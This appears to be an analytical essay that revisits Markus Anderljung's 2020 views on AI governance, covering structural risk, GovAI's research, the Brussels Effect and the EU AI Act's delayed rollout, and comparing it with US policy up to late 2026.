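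The three-way split comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They thought that analysts had described accidents and misuse well, but that some dangers fit neither heading, such as the risk that AI destabilises nuclear deterrence. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, the enemy would fear losing them in a first strike and have a reason to launch early, even if the system worked as intended and its owner only wanted to be safe. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, defended the third category on similar grounds.

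The share of risk in each category is hard to estimate because a single disaster can belong in all three. For example, a company racing its rivals might cut its safety tests short and release a flawed model, which a terrorist then exploits. If "structural" covers every disaster in which bad incentives played some part, then most AI risk is almost certainly structural, but that claim is not very informative. The claim is much more interesting, and much harder to defend, if the term covers only harm that would happen without any malfunction or malice. Anderljung's examples of unemployment and the value of labour fit this narrower definition, while competitive pressure fits the broader one better.

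The label also affects whom people hold responsible. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents but still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, which might suit a company that had skimped on testing.

The best later argument for the narrow reading is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over these functions, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and any that keep using slower, more expensive humans fall behind their competitors. Changes in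 one domain also affect the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them. Humans could permanently lose control over the future without an AI coup or anyone planning it. This is a much fuller version of Anderljung's remark about labour and liberal values.

A critic can reply that people would notice. They would still have votes, property and laws for part of the transition, and AI systems that served them faithfully could warn them and help them organise. The argument depends on whether people can act together before they lose the means to do so. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that they can, because each step towards relying on AI makes sense to whoever takes it.

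People can put accidents and misuse first without disagreeing about the size of structural risk. They can argue that a pandemic leaves no time for correction while a slow loss of influence leaves some, and that a regulator can demand tests from a developer but has no equivalent party to approach about the declining value of labour. Accidents and misuse are also easier to estimate than the erosion of liberal values, for which nobody has a number comparable to Luca Righetti's estimate for misuse. Righetti, then the head of threat modelling at GovAI, modelled what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which means 12,000 more expected deaths a year. GovAI reported that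 six subject experts and five forecasters with excellent track records reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

Anderljung's later work falls mostly on this side. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he and his co-authors argued that the most capable models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and it is hard to stop a model's capabilities from spreading. They proposed safety standards, ways to enforce them, and registration and reporting requirements. GovAI's profile of him also lists papers on restricting capabilities that criminals could misuse, on "safety cases" in which a developer explains why a system is safe enough, and on acceptable levels of risk.

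This does not show that he changed his mind, since a person can think one problem is larger but work on another where progress is more likely. Some of the work also deals with structure, including competitive pressure, his second example. In 2025 he co-authored an analysis of AI companies that assess their risks relative to competitors. If a rival has already released a dangerous model, a company may reason that its own adds little risk and relax its precautions. GovAI reported concerns about policies that allow this. If every company follows such a policy, each can use the others to justify weaker precautions as safety standards fall across the industry.

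### The expertise he wanted

GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, and people now work in most of the areas of expertise that Anderljung wanted in 2020.

Economics has probably come furthest. A GovAI group working on it estimated that AI language models could directly speed up an average of 17% of the tasks in an American company's workforce, and 47% if companies partly built the models into their other software. This does not mean that the workers will lose their jobs. In a randomised trial on legal work, researchers tested a reasoning model and a system that looks up documents before it answers, and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most tasks. The plan for 2026 was to develop ways of tracking effects on the labour market and to study which workers recover best from disruption. This research also serves Anderljung's concern with structural risk, because the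 data would give early warning if mass unemployment threatened political stability.

Forecasting has become more specific. Researchers in the 2019 survey answered questions about machines that could do everything. In 2025, GovAI researchers helped survey forecasters and biologists on how growing AI capabilities would change the risk of an epidemic, and found that models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030. The answers to such specific questions are known soon, which lets people learn whose forecasts to trust.

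Anderljung had asked how one could set up a system to monitor computing power. GovAI's 2025 work on the topic was more about measurement. Two researchers forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds of training computation up to 2028, to help regulators whose rules apply only above a threshold. A paper by the philosopher Toby Ord examined what happens to AI governance as developers use more computation to run their models. A regulator who counts only training computation will then miss some of what makes a model capable.

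Several teams now write policy proposals. For example, one researcher advised the US Department of Labor on how to measure AI's effects on jobs, and others proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain.

Anderljung's example of institutional design was a successor to Facebook's Oversight Board. The closest match is GovAI's work on outside checks of AI companies. In 2025 its researchers worked out how independent reviewers could check whether a company was following its own safety framework, the document that sets out which risks the company won't accept and how it will avoid them. Anderljung has also co-authored a proposal for auditors to verify companies' claims about their safety and security. GovAI planned more research on auditing in 2026, as part of its work on how companies can comply with new legal requirements in California, New York and the EU.

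## Was he right about the importance of EU policy?

Anderljung made two claims about Europe that need separate tests. In his opening post, he wrote that work on EU AI policy was "plausibly comparably impactful" to work on US policy at the current margin, particularly over the next few years, while the European Commission turned its White Paper on AI into law. When a reader asked why, he added that the EU was much more likely than the United States to determine which legislation AI companies have to follow. He thought American legislators could do the same but probably wouldn't, because they were much less inclined to legislate.

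One claim is about where an extra person can do the most good, and the other is about whose laws will bind companies. The EU could set rules for the whole world, but an extra person could still add little there if thousands of capable people were already working on them. Working on EU policy could also do a lot of good even if the rules applied only within the EU, because 450 million people live there.

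The reader had also asked which policies to push for in Europe. Anderljung replied that he was "not quite sure", but that it seemed important to figure out. This gap matters more than it sounds, because if EU rules spread, any mistakes in them spread too. Someone with influence in Brussels but no considered view of what to ask for could do harm well beyond Europe.

### How a European rule spreads

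He expected EU rules to matter so much because of the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In its de facto form, companies apply the rules worldwide. In its de jure form, other governments copy them. Anderljung's examples were data protection and food safety. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the effect in a 2012 paper, and her 2020 book, which he recommended, gives five conditions for it:

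1. The EU market has to be large enough that a company would rather comply than leave.
2. The EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who can write workable rules and punish companies that break them.
3. EU standards have to be stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise, companies that already follow their home country's rules have nothing to change.
4. The rules have to apply to something that cannot move away. An investor can shift capital to another country to escape a rule, but a company cannot move Europe's consumers.
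5. Separate versions of the product for different regions have to be costly.

Market size, regulatory capacity, strict rules and immobility explain why a company follows EU rules in Europe. Whether it also follows them in Texas depends on the cost of maintaining two versions of its product.

Suppose a company has built a version of its hiring software that meets EU rules. In this invented example, selling that version outside the EU too would cost €8 million a year in paperwork and lost sales, while maintaining a second version for other markets would cost €12 million. The company would save €4 million by complying everywhere, so a job applicant in Texas would get protections that Texas legislators never voted for. If its engineers could instead turn the EU features on and off by region for €1 million, complying only in the EU would be €7 million cheaper, and the applicant in Texas would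 not get those protections.

If buyers outside Europe see EU compliance as a sign of quality and their purchases add €7.5 million in profit, complying everywhere has a net cost of only €0.5 million, and even the cheap switch is not worth building.

Other governments may then adopt the same rules. A company that already complies everywhere has a reason to lobby for them in its home country, because it would lose little and its local competitors would lose more. Anderljung could imagine several ways the effect might fail for AI, and he was "very keen to see someone start researching" them.

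### The study he had asked for

He later did some of that research himself. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) examined the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It put heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and medical devices, and required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. Siegmann and Anderljung based their analysis on a modified version of Bradford's conditions and on the history of EU rules on privacy, product liability and product safety.

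They tentatively concluded that both forms of the Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the Act. They were most confident about high-risk systems sold by multinational companies, especially medical devices, some software for managing workers, some legal technology and some biometric systems. They expected the rules to spread less for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. High-risk products as a whole made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

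The type of requirement also mattered. Companies were more likely to extend a rule worldwide if it was cheap to apply to each extra product, made the product look better, or forced a change early in development, because making two versions would then mean running two projects. The authors thought countries with close trade ties to the EU were the most likely to copy the Act. They thought California could plausibly follow, but that the US federal government was unlikely to.

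Alex Engler was more sceptical two months earlier in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. He agreed about regulated products, because a factory saves money by running one production line. He also expected the Act to change platforms like LinkedIn everywhere, since its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. But he pointed out that a lot of hiring software works differently. A developer may build separate models for each job opening and language, and can apply the EU's rules to only the European ones. In the worked example's terms, Engler thought many software companies had the €1 million switch.

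The two analyses differ less than this suggests, because both predicted strong effects for regulated products and weaker ones for local software. They disagreed more clearly about chatbots. Engler expected most websites to disclose their chatbots worldwide because a notice is so easy to add, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected a very weak effect because it is just as easy to show the notice only to Europeans. When both options cost companies almost nothing, Bradford's theory doesn't predict which they will choose, and they probably choose based on habit or reputation.

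Engler also doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. The Act leaves technical details to European standards bodies, which work closely with international ones, and foreign companies and governments can influence both. An EU rule that spreads abroad might therefore be partly American or Japanese in origin.

### The AI Act's slow start

The EU published the final Act in July 2024, but most of the rules that Siegmann and Anderljung expected to spread don't yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July 2026, amended the Act to make it easier to implement. The new dates are below, next to the 2022 forecasts.

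| Part of the Act | Forecast of a de facto effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | Likely for some | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Likely for some | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans | Unlikely | Eight since February 2025, a ninth since December 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content | Very weak | August 2026, or December 2026 for some existing systems |
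| General-purpose models | Possible | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Nobody can properly check the most confident forecasts before 2028, though some companies may comply early.

The delay happened partly because the standards were not ready. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

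This casts doubt on the 2022 report's reasoning, which counted the EU's regulatory capacity among the reasons to expect a Brussels Effect. Academic critics have focused on the same weakness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. If she is right, other governments have less reason to treat the Act as a model.

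Some countries have passed AI laws that resemble the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one. But similar laws are weak evidence of copying because, as Siegmann and Anderljung noted, it is hard to tell whether a country is following the EU or responding to the same need. Copying may also change little in practice. They found that more than a dozen countries had adopted versions of the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which had led to little significant litigation even in the EU.

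### The rules for general-purpose models

The EU has moved faster on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but the Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. A Code of Practice, written by independent experts, sets out how developers can comply. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of one of the code's four working groups. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025.

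Signing is voluntary. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that Meta had announced it would not sign. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the Commission's list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

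Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

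By November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Its questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

All this supports Anderljung's claim that the EU would determine which laws AI companies have to follow. Even a critic of the Act, Nagrath (2026), wrote in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* that it binds any provider in the world whose models or systems reach users in the EU. She argued that the costs could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up.

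But the Brussels Effect is different from this legal reach. It occurs when companies behave differently outside Europe because of EU rules. In theory, general-purpose models are good candidates, because a developer trains a model once and the testing and security work protects users everywhere. Training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. However, a company can release a model later in Europe or change what European users see.

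The evidence that the Code has changed behaviour is thin. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety work lines up with the Code. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Code existed, and the Commission says the safety chapter describes "state-of-the-art practices". The Code may have copied the leading companies' practices more than it changed them. It could still be useful by making it harder for those companies to weaken their practices and by forcing less careful developers to catch up.

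The importance of EU policy also depends on enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect. In an open letter that Uuk described, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and some researchers warned that the most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

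### The American comparison

Anderljung was right about Washington's reluctance to legislate. By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a binding law on frontier AI (the most capable models). In September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed commitments with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described this as sticking to self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's code, signed the American commitments.

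His comparison left out US state laws. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York passed its own law on frontier models. AI companies therefore face binding American rules, though California caps fines at $1 million per violation. Frameworks and incident reports are also central to the EU's code, so California may have been influenced by the EU, as Siegmann and Anderljung had thought plausible, or it may have taken the ideas directly from the companies' own frameworks. Colorado came closer to copying the Act itself with a 2024 law on high-risk AI, but postponed it in 2025.

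The federal position may change. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised. In response, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement. Its officials evidently don't expect companies and foreign governments to adopt enough of the EU's rules without one.

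The claim that EU and US work were comparably valuable is much harder to test, because it depends on what one more person would have changed. The years after 2020 were a good time to work on EU policy. The Act was still open to major changes after 2021, as its chapter on general-purpose models shows, and the Code gave outside experts, including Anderljung, a direct part in writing the details. In the US, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. But the US has also restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and nothing the EU has done gives it similar influence over who can build the most powerful models. Someone who helped to design those controls may have had more impact than anyone working on the Act. It therefore seems fair to call EU and US work "plausibly comparable", but not to make a stronger claim.

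### GovAI's move to Washington

On 13 November 2026, GovAI announced that it had opened a permanent office in Washington and hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. It called the next few years a critical period for US AI policy and said the need for expertise and talent there was growing quickly.

This is compatible with Anderljung's view, because his claim was about the value of extra work in 2020, and he tied it to the few years in which the White Paper would become law. Extra work is usually most valuable while people are still deciding what a law will contain. In 2020 the Commission had not yet published a draft of the AI Act, so researchers could influence its basic design. By late 2026 the Act was law and the EU had already amended it once, while Congress had yet to settle on a federal approach, so someone who preferred Brussels in 2020 could consistently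 choose Washington in 2026.

The move counts against the strongest version of his other claim. If EU rules already determined how American companies behaved everywhere, Washington would have much less left to decide, and there would be less reason to hire dozens of people to study it.
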